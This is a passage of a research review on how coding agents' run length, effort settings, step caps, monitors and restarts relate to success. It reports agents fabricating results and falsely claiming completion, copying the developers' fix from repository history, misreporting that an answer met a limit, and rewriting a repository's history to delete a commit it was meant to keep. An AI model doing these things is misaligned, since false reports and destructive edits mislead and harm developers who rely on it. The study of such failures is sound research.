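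Other agents could continue but treat the task as finished and stop. The small coding model mentioned earlier, a version of Google's Gemma, did this in nearly all its unsolved runs. *Contain, Conform, Compare* notes that this model generates text so quickly that an eight-minute limit per task would rarely stop it.

The Haiku agent in *ScienceIDE* often failed quickly, averaging 7.7 minutes of an allowed hour. In 74.9% of its attempts, it returned code that scored no better than the defective code it started with. But a short run did not by itself indicate failure. Astra averaged 9.4 minutes per task and solved 63.1% of its tasks.

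Some agents stop too soon because their own tests pass even when the code is wrong. On one of the physics tasks with the logarithm mistake, Astra failed in some attempts and succeeded in another. Its tests passed in both cases because they only compared repeated runs of its own code, which checked that the results were consistent but not that they were correct. In another task, Claude Fable 5.1 and Astra made the correct edit but failed because they left out four groups of required output files.

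Stopping without a final test does not predict failure well either. On SWE-bench Verified, Shu and colleagues found no recognised test command near the end of 63.2% of resolved runs and 58.2% of failed ones. On SWE-bench Pro, failed runs were somewhat more likely to lack one near the end.

Shu and colleagues also found that 9.5% of failed runs and 7.6% of resolved ones ended with a message that claimed success without a passing test after the last edit. They recorded a passing test command on fewer than 5% of tasks for each of the five agents, so nearly every run lacks a passing test after the last edit. The rule for flagging these messages therefore depends mostly on whether the final message contains a word like "fixed" or "done".

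Some agents invent evidence of success, which is a more serious problem. Zhao and colleagues found fabricated results or false claims of completion in 26% of failed runs, including many in which the agent mostly did something else after lock-in. In 84% of these cases, the fabrication began at or after lock-in, so it was usually a response to a run that had already gone wrong. Someone who read only the closing message could mistake either a short or a long failed run for a success.

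## Experiments that make an agent work more or less

Logs record how long a run was and whether it succeeded, but not what would have happened if the agent had worked more or less on the same task. Some researchers have tested this by changing the model's effort setting or the step cap, or by sending the agent messages during the run. Because they choose the setting and use the same tasks throughout, harder tasks or a different agent can't explain a difference in average success. A higher effort setting usually lengthens runs and raises success somewhat, and a higher step cap helps up to a point. Extra steps rarely seem to break a fix that already works.

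### Where the extra actions go

Many models have a reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much the model thinks before each reply and can also change how it uses tools. Badertdinov and Golubev collected 143,209 trajectories from 125 agent configurations. They compared four effort levels for Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, running the agent twice on the same 110 tasks at each level. From the lowest level to the highest, runs averaged 31.3, 35.5, 39.8 and 54.4 actions.

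| Average per run | Low | Medium | Extra high | Change from low to extra high (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All actions | 31.3 | 35.5 | 54.4 | +23.0 (16.5 to 27.8) |
| Searching and reading | 14.4 | 17.8 | 27.1 | +12.7 (11.0 to 14.5) |
| Changes to files | 5.4 | 6.1 | 8.3 | +3.0 (2.3 to 3.6) |
| Test runs | 4.7 | 4.5 | 5.4 | +0.7 (−1.8 to 2.3) |
| Unproductive tail | 6.1 | 4.3 | 5.6 | −0.5 (−5.6 to 2.5) |

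More than half of the extra actions were searches and file reads. The number of test runs barely changed, but the agent reviewed its own changes after the last edit in 66.8% of runs at the highest level and 12.7% at the lowest.

The unproductive tail is the number of actions after the agent's last productive one, not counting the final submission. An action is productive if it changes a non-test file without an error or runs a test that passes. If an agent edits a file, sees a test pass, reads one more file and submits, the tail is one action. The tail did not clearly grow with effort, but the interval is wide relative to the tail's length of about six actions. The measure also counts wrong edits as productive, so if an agent rewrote the same function 20 times, its tail would start only after the last rewrite.

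Another of their measures, consecutive repeated failures, counts failed actions that immediately repeat an identical failed action. Two identical failures in a row count as one, and a different command in between restarts the count. The measure misses an agent that keeps failing with slightly different text, as in the editing loops described earlier. Badertdinov and Golubev's comparison of effort levels doesn't include it.

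Badertdinov and Golubev included both measures among the six they used to compare the 60 pairs of equally successful agents described earlier. In 58 of the pairs, the two agents differed clearly on at least three of the six, far more often than chance would explain. But the paper doesn't report success rates by effort level, so its data can't show whether the extra reading helped Opus 4.8.

### Success and cost at each effort level

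Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) also measured success in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* They ran eight models on 89 Terminal-Bench tasks and 44 SWE-bench Pro tasks, once per task at each effort level. The table gives the share of tasks solved at the lowest and highest effort levels they tested with reasoning switched on.

| Model | Terminal-Bench, lowest | Terminal-Bench, highest | SWE-bench Pro, lowest | SWE-bench Pro, highest |
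|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49.4% | 70.8% | 47.7% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.2% | 74.2% | 50.0% | 61.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.4% | 82.0% | 59.1% | 59.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.3% | 75.3% | 56.8% | 50.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 71.9% | 71.9% | 54.5% | 43.2% |
| Inkling | 31.5% | 37.1% | 25.0% | 54.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 77.5% | 73.0% | 54.5% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 56.2% | 69.7% | 54.5% | 72.7% |

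Averaged over the eight models, success rose by 8 to 9 points on each benchmark. The results for single models are much less certain, because one task is worth 2.3 points on SWE-bench Pro. Time and cost limits may also have lowered success at the highest levels. Terminal-Bench has time limits, and SWE-bench Pro runs that cost more than $5 counted as failures even if they passed the tests.

The SWE-bench Pro figures come from a corrected version of the benchmark. In the original, the project's stored history could include the developers' fix, and agents looked for it more often at higher effort. Sol read the fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at the highest level, and its success rate rose from 61.4% to 77.3%. After Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate was 59.1% at both levels. For this model, the apparent benefit of effort on SWE-bench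 Pro may have come mostly from reading the fix.

In one run at the highest reasoning level, Sol wrote its own fix, then found the developers' fix in the repository history, used that instead, and checked that the two files matched exactly. This took 27 calls and cost $1.00. With reasoning switched off, Sol solved the same task from the bug report and the code in 15 calls, for $0.19.

Sun and colleagues compared effort levels on tasks that a model solved at every level, where the extra effort wasn't needed. On the corrected SWE-bench Pro, the highest level cost 1.8 to 25.6 times as much as the lowest on these tasks, depending on the model. On the original version, Sol averaged 14.7 calls at low effort and 28.4 at the highest. Those longer runs all succeeded, so their length did not indicate failure.

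Some of the additional work was checking. On Terminal-Bench, Claude Sonnet 5's checks rose from 6.6 to 12.3 per run on tasks it passed at both ends of the scale, and from 4.3 to 5.5 on tasks it failed at both. Sonnet 5 also labelled the steps, so these counts are approximate.

Lowering the effort setting can make a run longer. On the tasks GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every level, it averaged 21.5 calls with reasoning switched off, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and cost 4.58 times as much. An effort setting changes the amount of thinking, the number of steps and the approach together, so a rise in success can't be credited to the extra steps alone.

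### Tasks that only the lower level solved

When Sun and colleagues raised Sol's effort from high to extra high on Terminal-Bench, it solved five new tasks and lost eight it had solved before. On a task about inserting a DNA sequence, the low-effort run passed, while the run at the highest effort level reported that its answer met a numerical limit when the benchmark's checker found that it did not. GLM-5.2 lost a task about removing secrets from a code repository. At maximum effort it checked more, but it also rewrote the repository's history and deleted a commit it was supposed to keep.

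Chance alone would produce many such reversals, so these examples don't by themselves show that the agent overworked the task. Sol's outcome changed on 13 of 89 tasks, or about one in seven. Ben Sghaier and colleagues saw a similar rate, one pair in eight, without changing any settings, although they used a different model and benchmark.

Sun and colleagues also analysed four runs per task and level on DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 longer tasks. They counted a task as lost only if the model solved it at least once at the lower level and failed all four runs at the higher one. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 5 lost 12 tasks and gained 7 between high and extra high, but they conclude that such reversals occur at rates comparable to chance.

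Their retry data support this. If high effort seriously hurt performance on particular tasks, a low-effort attempt followed by a high-effort one when it failed should work better than two high-effort attempts. On DeepSWE, two high-effort attempts did better for all five models with data. Sol solved 79.9% of tasks that way and 76.8% with one attempt at each level. Extra effort may still hurt performance on some tasks, but on too few to outweigh its benefits.

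### When the right change is no change

Extra effort might do more harm when the agent has nothing to fix. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) took 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and applied the correct fix before the agent started. The agent still received the original bug report, and succeeded only if it left the working code alone, though it could add tests or comments. The tested agents made unnecessary changes in 35% to 65% of cases.

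Raising effort made little difference to how often GPT-5.4 mini correctly left the code alone. It did so in 61.5% of cases at low effort and in 63.3%, 64.3% and 65.8% at the three higher levels, with a margin of error of about 7 points on each figure. In the main experiment, the same model scored 60.5% at the highest level. The two results at the highest level therefore differed by 5.3 points, more than the 4.3-point difference between the lowest and highest levels.

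The instructions mattered far more. Asking GPT-5.4 mini to edit the code lowered its rate from 60.5% to 36.5%. Asking it to reproduce the bug first, and to make no changes if the bug was gone, raised the rate to 88.5%.

One of Gloaguen and colleagues' comparisons also shows that a behavior can be more common in successful runs without raising the success rate much when the agent is told to do it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to reproduce the bug before editing in 49.2% of the runs that correctly left the code alone, but in only 30.0% of the others. When the agent was told to reproduce the bug first, without being told that it could then stop, reproduction before editing rose from 42.5% to 70.0% of runs, but the success rate only moved from 65.0% to 65.5%. Adding permission to make no changes raised the success rate to 80.5%.

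But the instructions giving that permission also made Sonnet 4.6 more likely to leave the code alone when it contained a wrong or incomplete fix, from 70.7% to 81.3% of cases.

### Raising and lowering the step cap

A step cap changes the amount of work more directly. In *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents*, Shepard and Albrecht (2026) capped a small Qwen model at 25, 50, 100 or 200 steps on SWE-bench Verified. They also varied the notes it received about each project. It got either no notes, a general description with standard advice, or a version that Shepard and Albrecht had refined by testing it on invented bugs and revising it where it fell short.

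| Steps allowed | Resolved, no notes | Resolved, general notes | Resolved, refined notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 24.4% | 21.8% | 24.2% |
| 50 | 27.6% | 29.8% | 23.4% |
| 100 | 23.6% | 29.6% | 30.8% |
| 200 | 25.5% | 28.3% | 33.0% |

Without notes, the agent used about 2.3 times as many tokens at 200 steps as at 25 and resolved about the same share of tasks. With the refined notes, that share rose by almost 9 points. Those notes told the agent to reproduce the bug and trace its cause before editing, which Shepard and Albrecht think needs more than 50 steps to help. The bottom row averages four trials, but the others come from single trials, so small differences between them, such as the dip at 50 steps, may be chance.

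Shepard and Albrecht also looked for signs that extra steps had hurt the agent. Without notes, it resolved 43 tasks with a cap of 50 steps that it failed with a cap of 100. It had found a correct fix and then spoiled it in only 2 of the 43. The most common reason for the different outcomes, in 18 cases, was that the two runs had explored the code differently.

Other experiments also find diminishing returns. *SWE-Dev* (2025) reports that a 32-billion-parameter model resolved 34.0% of SWE-bench Verified tasks with 30 rounds and 36.6% with 75. On *RoadmapBench* (2026), where agents upgrade software from one version to another, most models gained little after 200 steps. Outside coding, success on *EpiBench* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, rose when the cap on tool calls went from 5 to 10 but hardly changed from 10 to 15, because by then few failures came from running out of calls. These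 results fit the finding from repeated runs that accuracy levels off as cost rises.

Researchers can also estimate the effect of a lower cap by cutting off recorded runs. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) applies a rule by Gao and Peng to five sets of runs by Qwen3.6-27B. The rule ends any run that reaches the 75th percentile of the agent's usual length. It saved 13% to 21% of the cost but lowered the success rate by 8 to 16 percentage points. Since the rule ends about a quarter of the runs, this drop means that roughly a third to two thirds of the runs it ended would have succeeded.

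If the scaffold instead submitted whatever patch existed at the cap, the loss was at most 4.3 points. So in many of the long successful runs, the agent already had a working fix by then but kept working. These runs differ from those prolonged by hard tasks or loops, and ending them early loses nothing if the scaffold keeps the patch.

Replays like this assume that the agent would have behaved the same way up to the cut, but its behavior can depend on what it knows about the cap. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) describes agents with a limit of 120 commands. When the scaffold didn't show them how many they had used, they tended to use all 120 exploring and submit nothing.

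Asking an agent to be brief may not reduce its work. *Done, But Still Working* also tested an instruction to keep each thought to two short sentences, on 115 tasks with two runs each. Cost fell by 3.9%, runs averaged 49.8 steps instead of 50.6, and the success rate changed by 0.4 points. An earlier pilot had suggested savings of 13% to 23%.

More selective stopping can shorten runs without lowering the resolution rate. *EET* (2026) describes a method that uses records of earlier tasks to decide when to stop. With GPT-5-mini, the method cut model calls by 30% in the Trae Agent scaffold, and the resolution rate was 66.2% both with and without the method.

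### Interrupting loops during a run

If loops cause failures, breaking them should raise the success rate. Liu and colleagues added a monitor to SWE-agent that steps in when the agent repeats a cycle without progress, stays too long in one phase, or skips a phase such as testing its fix. They reran tasks on which the agent had shown such problems. Repetitive cycles fell by more than 90%, runs became shorter, and the success rate rose.

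However, they selected these tasks because the first run had gone badly. A second run without the monitor would probably also loop less and succeed more often, because the first run's trouble was partly bad luck. Only a comparison with such reruns can separate the monitor's effect from luck. The monitor could also interrupt useful work, because one of its triggers is five steps of searching without an edit, and stronger agents tend to make their first edit later.

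*Wink* (2026) evaluates a similar system that detects misbehaviour and sends the agent a correction. Agents recovered in 90.9% of the runs with one correction and 79.1% of the runs with several. A run counted as recovered if a language model, reading the next 15 steps, did not see the same misbehaviour again, so an agent that stopped repeating itself could count as recovered and still write the wrong fix.

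*Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a different kind of message on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Whenever GPT-5 opened a file that at least three of six other models had also opened on that task, the scaffold sent it a message that the file was relevant. These messages indicate where to work but don't directly break a loop. The success rate rose from 66.0% to 69.0%, which could be chance (p = 0.08). With messages based on the developers' fix, which wouldn't be available in normal use, the gain was 4.6 points and clearly significant.

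The 3-point gain was the net result of 39 tasks gained and 24 lost. Outcomes changed on 12.6% of the tasks, again about as many as might change between two plain runs. Kim and colleagues suggest that some of the losses occurred because the message sent the agent to the wrong place, since the real fix changed only about half of the files that the other models agreed on.

Kim and colleagues also studied 914 failed SWE-agent runs in which the agent had edited the right functions but the final code was wrong. In 266 of them, the agent had edited the right file at least three times, but none of those edits remained in the final code. This happened in 10.5% of the shortest quarter of runs and 52.9% of the longest quarter. They note that the repeated editing may have made the runs longer.

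In another 97 runs, the agent came close to the developers' fix and then overwrote or damaged it. This happened at about the same rate, 10% to 11%, in every quarter of the runs by length. It should also have become more common with length if longer runs simply gave agents more chances to ruin good work. In five of the 97, the intermediate edit matched the developers' fix exactly, and all five edits passed the hidden tests when Kim and colleagues submitted them. Saving the code whenever it passes the tests would have rescued these five runs, but they are a tiny share of the failures. Shepard and Albrecht likewise found only two spoiled fixes among 43.

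### Why the average effect can't identify a failing run

These experiments estimate how much the success rate changes when an agent works more. Extra work can raise the success rate even when long runs are likely to fail.

Suppose an agent tries equal numbers of easy and hard tasks.

| Effort | Steps, easy task | Resolved, easy tasks | Steps, hard task | Resolved, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
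| Low | 20 | 80% | 40 | 20% |
| High | 30 | 85% | 60 | 30% |

Raising the effort helps on both kinds of task and lifts the overall success rate from 50% to 57.5%. At high effort, 60-step runs still fail 70% of the time, compared with 15% for 30-step runs, but lowering the effort on the tasks that take 60 steps would make failure even more likely.

The experiments are even less useful for comparing two runs of one task at the same effort level, which a rater may have to do. Those runs differ in length because of what happened in each, such as a lucky first search, a loop, or more checking after the fix already worked. Changing the effort setting alters how often these things happen, but doesn't show which of them made a particular run long or short.

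## Forecasting failure while a run is still going

A step count is easy to collect during a run, and when one agent works through many different tasks, the count gives some warning of which runs will fail. But it barely helps predict which of two runs by the same agent on the same task will fail. Early in a run, predictors trained on the contents of the log usually do little better.

### From Cliff's delta to an alarm

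The Cliff's deltas that Mehtiyev and Assunção published for single agents convert directly into a measure of how well length ranks runs. Delta is $L - S$, the share of pairs in which the failed run is longer minus the share in which it is shorter, and ties make up the remaining share $T$. Someone who always guesses that the longer run failed, and tosses a coin on ties, is right with probability

$$L + \frac{T}{2} = L + \frac{1 - L - S}{2} = \frac{1 + \delta}{2}.$$

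This number is the AUC (area under the ROC curve), which most studies of failure prediction report. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. A delta of 0.434 gives an AUC of 0.72. Among the 19 agents, the smallest delta, 0.173, gives 0.59, and the largest, 0.567, gives 0.78, so even for that agent the guess is wrong in about one pair in five.

The same alarm is right less often when the agent fails less often, and the AUC doesn't show this. For example, an alarm might catch 50% of failures and wrongly flag 20% of successes. If the agent fails on 600 of 1,000 runs, the alarm flags 300 failures and 80 successes, so 79% of the flagged runs fail. If the agent fails on only 200 of 1,000 runs, the alarm flags 100 failures and 160 successes, so 38% of the flagged runs fail.

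In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested a rule that stops runs on SWE-bench Verified based only on step count. They tuned it to stop about 25% of the runs that would have succeeded. Of the runs it stopped, 71% would have failed with Qwen3.5-9B, which fails 52% of the time, and 52% would have failed with Qwen3.6-27B, which fails about a third of the time.

### Nobody knows the final length during the run

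The deltas compare finished runs. At step 60, a run's final length is still unknown, and every run that gets that far has the same step count. The count therefore can't rank the runs that are still going and can only set a step limit. If half of all failed runs and a fifth of all resolved runs reach step 60, a rule that stops every run there is the alarm in the example above. Even when the rule correctly stops a failing run, it saves few steps, since a run that would have ended at step 65 has only five left.

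Researchers can accidentally give a predictor a run's final length by applying it after a set fraction of the run. A quarter of an 80-turn run is 20 turns and a quarter of a 20-turn run is five, so the amount of log reveals how long the run will be. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) rebuilt a published predictor that treats a log as a series of moves between types of activity. Its AUC was 0.630 when they applied it a quarter of the way through each run, and 0.566 when they applied it at a fixed turn with a similar amount of log to read. Final length alone predicted failure with an AUC of 0.614.

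### The step cap builds in a correlation

A run that reaches the step cap has the maximum length, and it often fails because it has no steps left. The cap therefore creates a link between length and failure even where none would otherwise exist.

Suppose that 60% of runs that finish naturally succeed, that length is unrelated to success among those runs, and that the cap cuts off 20% of all runs, which then fail. Out of 100 runs, 48 succeed, 32 finish and fail, and 20 fail at the cap. The capped runs are 38% of the failures and are longer than every success. The other failures are longer than a success half the time. That gives a delta of 0.38 and an AUC of 0.69, entirely because of the cap. Under these assumptions, delta always equals the share of failures that the cap cut off.

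*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports how often two agents hit a 100-step cap. Qwen3.6-27B hit the cap on 8% of its runs and failed on 32%, while Qwen3.5-9B hit it on 48% and failed on 66%. If every run that hit the cap failed, those runs made up about a quarter of Qwen3.6-27B's failures and almost three quarters of Qwen3.5-9B's. Predicting failure only from whether a run hit the cap could then give AUCs of about 0.63 and 0.86, respectively.

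Some capped runs would have failed with any number of steps, so the link between length and failure isn't purely an artefact of the cap. Leaving out capped runs doesn't solve the problem, because it also removes the agents that were stuck. A developer would need to rerun the capped runs with a higher cap to find out how many just needed more time.

### Trained predictors against a plain step count

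*AgentStop* (Pham, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2026) presents a failure predictor for agents that run on a laptop, where failed runs drain the battery. The predictor uses the number of tokens in each step, the overlap between neighbouring steps, and the probabilities the model gave to its least confident tokens. On question-answering and coding tasks, it cut the energy wasted on failures by 15% to 20% while losing less than 5% of the successes.

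Wang and colleagues compared a step count with a monitor that uses more information. The monitor is a small language model that reads the bug report and the agent's last eight steps. They trained it to predict the final outcome and how many of the target tests the code would pass at each point. Both methods had the same target false-alarm rates, meaning the share of otherwise successful runs they could stop.

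| Agent's model | False-alarm target | Failures caught, step count | Failures caught, monitor | Tokens saved, step count | Tokens saved, monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5% | 34.7% | 34.7% | 10.9% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 25% | 57.1% | 72.2% | 38.3% | 50.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 5% | 19.8% | 30.5% | 11.4% | 20.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 25% | 50.9% | 68.3% | 33.7% | 49.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5% | 17.8% | 22.7% | 12.0% | 16.0% |
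| Gemini 3 Flash | 25% | 32.5% | 44.8% | 30.2% | 37.1% |

The monitor usually caught more failures than the step count did. With Qwen3.5-9B at the 5% target, the two caught the same number, but the monitor saved more tokens because it raised the alarm earlier. The step count still did reasonably well for a rule that uses no information about what the agent does.

These results pool different tasks, so the monitor could be detecting hard tasks instead of runs that have gone wrong. Shi and Assunção (2026) tested for this in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, using seven models on SWE-bench Verified. They trained predictors on the text of the logs, without the bug report or the model's name, and compared them with scores that don't depend on what the agent did. The table covers the 2,840 runs still going after 20 steps.

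| Information used | AUC, all runs | AUC, different models on the same task |
|---|---|---|
| Share of 16 other models that fail the task | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Which model is running | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Which model is running, and length of the log so far | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Text of the log so far | 0.63 | 0.61 |

Predictions from the log's text were not significantly better than predictions from the model's identity and the log's length, and were far worse than predictions from task difficulty. When two models tried the same task and the generally stronger one failed, the text predictor ranked the pair correctly only 42% of the time, apparently because it detected which model was writing the log and gave the stronger one better odds. Adding its score to task difficulty and model identity gave no measurable improvement, and a small fine-tuned language model did no better.

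### Two runs by the same agent on the same task

A developer deciding whether to restart a run needs to know if it is going worse than the agent's usual attempt at the same task. A high AUC over many tasks doesn't show that a predictor can make that comparison. In an example from Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, an agent fixed one Django bug in nine of ten runs and another in one of ten. A predictor that gives every run on the first bug a predicted failure probability of 0.1, and every run on the second 0.9, has an AUC of 0.90 over the 20 runs but can't distinguish between runs on the same bug.

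They then used data with ten attempts per task to test a length-only predictor, which used the number of tokens so far, its logarithm and the number of turns. Over the first ten turns, its AUC between runs of the same task was 0.502 to 0.503. Across tasks, it outperformed a predictor that used the model's internal activations.

Predictors that also used error messages, repetition and the variety of tools had mixed results. For SWE-agent with three older Llama models, the same-task AUC rose from 0.52 after two turns to 0.65 after twenty. For OpenHands with the stronger Qwen3-Coder-480B, it stayed at 0.49 to 0.50. Weaker agents seem to fail in more recognisable ways, since the AUC after ten turns was 0.64 for the smallest Llama model and 0.57 for the largest.

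*Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with 147,002 runs from four combinations of model and scaffold. When a log reached 20,000 tokens, predictors based on action counts had same-task AUCs of 0.49 to 0.50. By then, the agent had already run a test in 88% of the active runs in the main dataset, so a lack of feedback can't fully explain these chance-level results. In that dataset, the AUC rose to 0.54 at 40,000 tokens, when 69% of runs were still going, and to 0.56 at 60,000, when only 23% were.

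Their adaptation of Wang and colleagues' monitor scored 0.50 at 20,000 tokens, but it checked each run only once and left out the training on intermediate test results. The original monitor raises no alarms in the first 20 steps, then checks every step. It may therefore detect trouble that appears later, though part of its advantage over the step count probably comes from recognising hard tasks. For Qwen3.6-27B, with a false-alarm target of 15%, the original caught 58% of failures, compared with 49% when the bug report was removed and 45% when the recent steps were removed.

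### Restarting runs to find where success was lost

A run may already be lost even if its length and log are ordinary. To find the point where a run is lost, Shen and colleagues measured how often an agent succeeded when it continued from different places in its own failed run.

Shen and colleagues rebuilt the project's state after a given step by rerunning the recorded commands in a fresh copy, and checked that the output and the changed files matched. The agent then received its own log up to that step and continued with a new random seed and its remaining steps. The share of continuations that passed the hidden tests estimates the chance of success from that point. They ran eight continuations from every fifth step up to step 50 and from every tenth step after that, and added more where the success rate dropped sharply. Each failed run needed 331 continuations on average.

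The method only works on tasks the agent sometimes solves, because otherwise there is no chance of success to lose. Qwen3.6-27B tried 150 tasks eight times each, and solved 77 every time and 28 never. Shen and colleagues kept the 21 tasks it solved two to six times, and sampled up to three failed runs of different lengths from each. After they dropped runs they couldn't reproduce exactly, 47 remained. These runs took 40 to 100 steps, but that range doesn't show how long failures usually are, because 18 of the 47 had hit the cap.

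The decisive step, where the chance of success fell most, came at a median of 28% of the way through the run, close to the early onset that Zhao and colleagues found in annotated logs. In 35 of the 47 runs, it came no later than the agent's first edit, and it was usually only a read. In one matplotlib run, after the agent had opened the right class, 9 of 32 continuations from that point succeeded. The agent then decided that the spacing bug must be in another class and searched for that class, after which none of 32 continuations succeeded. The harm came from committing to this wrong idea rather than from the search itself.

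Most runs had no such cliff. In 30 of the 47, no single drop made up half of the total loss. The procedure also locates the decisive step imprecisely. In simulations, it came within three steps of the correct step only 47% of the time.

Clear signs of trouble often came after the decisive step. In 40 of the 47 runs, a traceback, failing test or similar error appeared after the first edit, and the other seven runs never showed one. Zhao and colleagues found that such errors are about as common in successful runs. A step count would not help at the decisive step either. The median run in this sample had 75 steps, which puts the decisive step at around step 20, and half of all the agent's runs last at least 58 steps.

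The cap affects these estimates too, because a continuation from step 90 has only ten steps left. Shen and colleagues repeated the procedure on ten runs, allowing the full 100 steps from every point. The decisive step stayed within three steps of its original position in six runs and came later in the other four. For Qwen3.5-9B, which hit the cap much more often, it came later in all ten. The true turning points may therefore be somewhat later than 28%.

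### First mistakes are hard to find in the log

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked people to mark the first mistake in 2,518 runs from software, computer-use and science tasks. They then asked six leading models to find the same steps. The best model found the first mistake in 26.8% of the software runs, and accuracy fell as the logs got longer. In 84.1% of failed software and computer-use runs, the last step looked correct.

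Mistakes clustered. In software runs, a step was wrong 40.4% of the time after a wrong step and 3.0% after a correct one. A monitor that could recognise wrong steps would therefore have a much better signal than a count of steps or tool calls. But a first mistake is weak evidence of failure in software work, because agents that made one still solved the task 72% of the time. Rahman and colleagues attribute this to tests and error messages, which often catch what the agent overlooks.

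Shen and colleagues tested whether an agent's chance of success falls at the step that a model marks as the first mistake. They gave four models Rahman and colleagues' instructions and measured the chance of success before and after 95 of the marked steps. It didn't fall at 64 of them. The two newest models also marked a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs, so a developer who restarted runs at the marked steps would throw away a lot of good work.

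### What acting on a warning gains

An alarm is useful only if acting on it works better than letting the run continue. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs under fixed token budgets to find how accurate an early alarm must be. For one agent, stopping runs after five turns helped only when the same-task AUC reached about 0.84 to 0.93. The early monitors they tested scored 0.50 to 0.55. Spending the budget on tasks that had been easy for another model worked much better, though this requires earlier results on the same tasks.

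Restarting also has a drawback, because the new run must repeat the exploration. Srinivasan and colleagues replayed runs in which the original and its replacement shared a budget. With SWE-agent, Qwen3.5-122B and a limit of 75,000 tokens, letting runs continue solved 28.7% of attempts. Restarting the worst-scoring half at 20,000 tokens solved 20.7% and used slightly more tokens. Continuing had the better combination of success and token use in 216 of the 224 configurations they tried.

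Even though Wang and colleagues gave each replacement run a fresh budget, restarting from scratch raised Qwen3.6-27B's success rate only from 66.6% to 66.8%. When the new run could inspect and reuse the old run's edits, the rate rose to 71.8%, and the process used 44% more tokens than a single attempt. So the abandoned runs often contained useful work.

Better timing could make even restarting from scratch worthwhile. Shen and colleagues used their measured success rates to choose restart points for 30 failed runs, at step 7 on average. Fresh runs given the remaining steps succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% for continuing. But choosing those points took hundreds of continuations per run, too many for any live monitor to run. They estimate that restarting every run at step 10 would lower the success rate by 7 percentage points.

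A developer can avoid false alarms by waiting for the run to end and retrying only if a reliable test shows that it failed. Huang calculated that, for the GPT-5 runs described earlier, allowing up to four attempts instead of one raised the average cost per completed task from $0.70 to $1.32. The extra completions cost much more than that average. The success rates below, calculated from Huang's figures, are for the tasks still unsolved before each attempt.

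| Attempt | Success rate on remaining tasks | Cost per additional completion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | $0.70 |
| 2 | 16% | $3.02 |
| 3 | 7% | $6.96 |
| 4 | 5% | $10.14 |

Retries succeed less often because the easy tasks tend to succeed first and mostly hard ones remain, not because the agent gets worse between attempts. Huang illustrates this with equal numbers of easy tasks, which succeed 90% of the time, and hard tasks, which succeed 10% of the time. Hard tasks make up 90% of the failures after one attempt, so the success rate falls from 50% on the first attempt to 18% on the second. A perfect early alarm would shorten each failed attempt, but it wouldn't make the remaining tasks any easier.

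## Whether people give credit for visible work

People often take effort as a sign of quality, and seeing that work is under way tends to raise their opinion of the result. Extra work or a longer wait usually doesn't raise it further, and slowness can count against a machine. Most of the evidence comes from studies of poems, travel websites, chatbot answers and ride bookings rather than coding. Two studies involve coding agents, but the raters in one never saw a log, and the other mainly records how developers behave while an agent works.

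### Effort as a shortcut for judging quality

The best-known study is *The effort heuristic* (2004), by Kruger, Wirtz, Van Boven and Altermatt. Everyone in the first experiment read the same poem. According to the encyclopedia article *Effort heuristic*, the researchers told some readers that the poet had spent 4 hours on it and others 18 hours, then combined ratings of liking and quality into one score. The second experiment used paintings and claimed times of 4 and 26 hours. In both experiments, people rated work more highly when told it had taken longer.

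These participants saw a finished work and were told how many hours it took. They didn't watch anyone write or paint, so the experiments tested the effect of knowing about effort, not of seeing it. The result is also less reliable than its fame suggests. Ziano, Yeung and colleagues (2023) repeated both experiments in *"The Effort Heuristic" Revisited*. Their first attempt supported the painting result but not the poem result, and a revised poem experiment gave mixed results.

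The results may be inconsistent partly because the shortcut depends on what people believe makes work good. Cho and Schwarz (2008), in *Of great art and untalented artists*, gave some participants the idea that good art takes effort and others the idea that it takes talent. In a subtler version, they only changed whether participants judged the quality of the work or the talent of the artist first. Participants rated work that took more effort as better only when they had in mind that good art takes effort.

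Developers who believe that hard bugs need a long investigation might be impressed by sixty tool calls, but developers could also believe that a good engineer goes straight to the cause, and they might take the same log as a sign that the agent was floundering.

### Showing the work and doing more of it

A person watching a coding agent sees the work itself, which is closer to Buell and Norton's (2011) experiments on what they called the labor illusion. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) summarises these experiments, in which participants used simulated travel and dating websites. Some watched a display of the work while they waited, such as a list of the airlines the site was searching, and others got identical results at once. Those who watched the display valued the service more.

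Buell and Norton also varied how many sites the service searched, which made no difference to how much people valued it. When they varied the wait from 10 to 60 seconds, people valued the service more if they saw the display, whatever the wait, but tended to value it less as the wait grew.

Agents usually show their work as they go, so a rater comparing two runs typically sees work in both, but in different amounts. If the labor illusion carries over to coding, which Buell and Norton didn't test, a log of sixty tool calls should get no more credit than a log of five.

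Efendić and colleagues (2020) found that participants rated algorithms' predictions as less accurate, and relied on them less, when the predictions arrived slowly. Slowness didn't undermine their trust in human predictions. Participants took a slow response as a sign of effort in both cases, but they thought prediction was easy for an algorithm, so they didn't treat its effort as a sign of quality.

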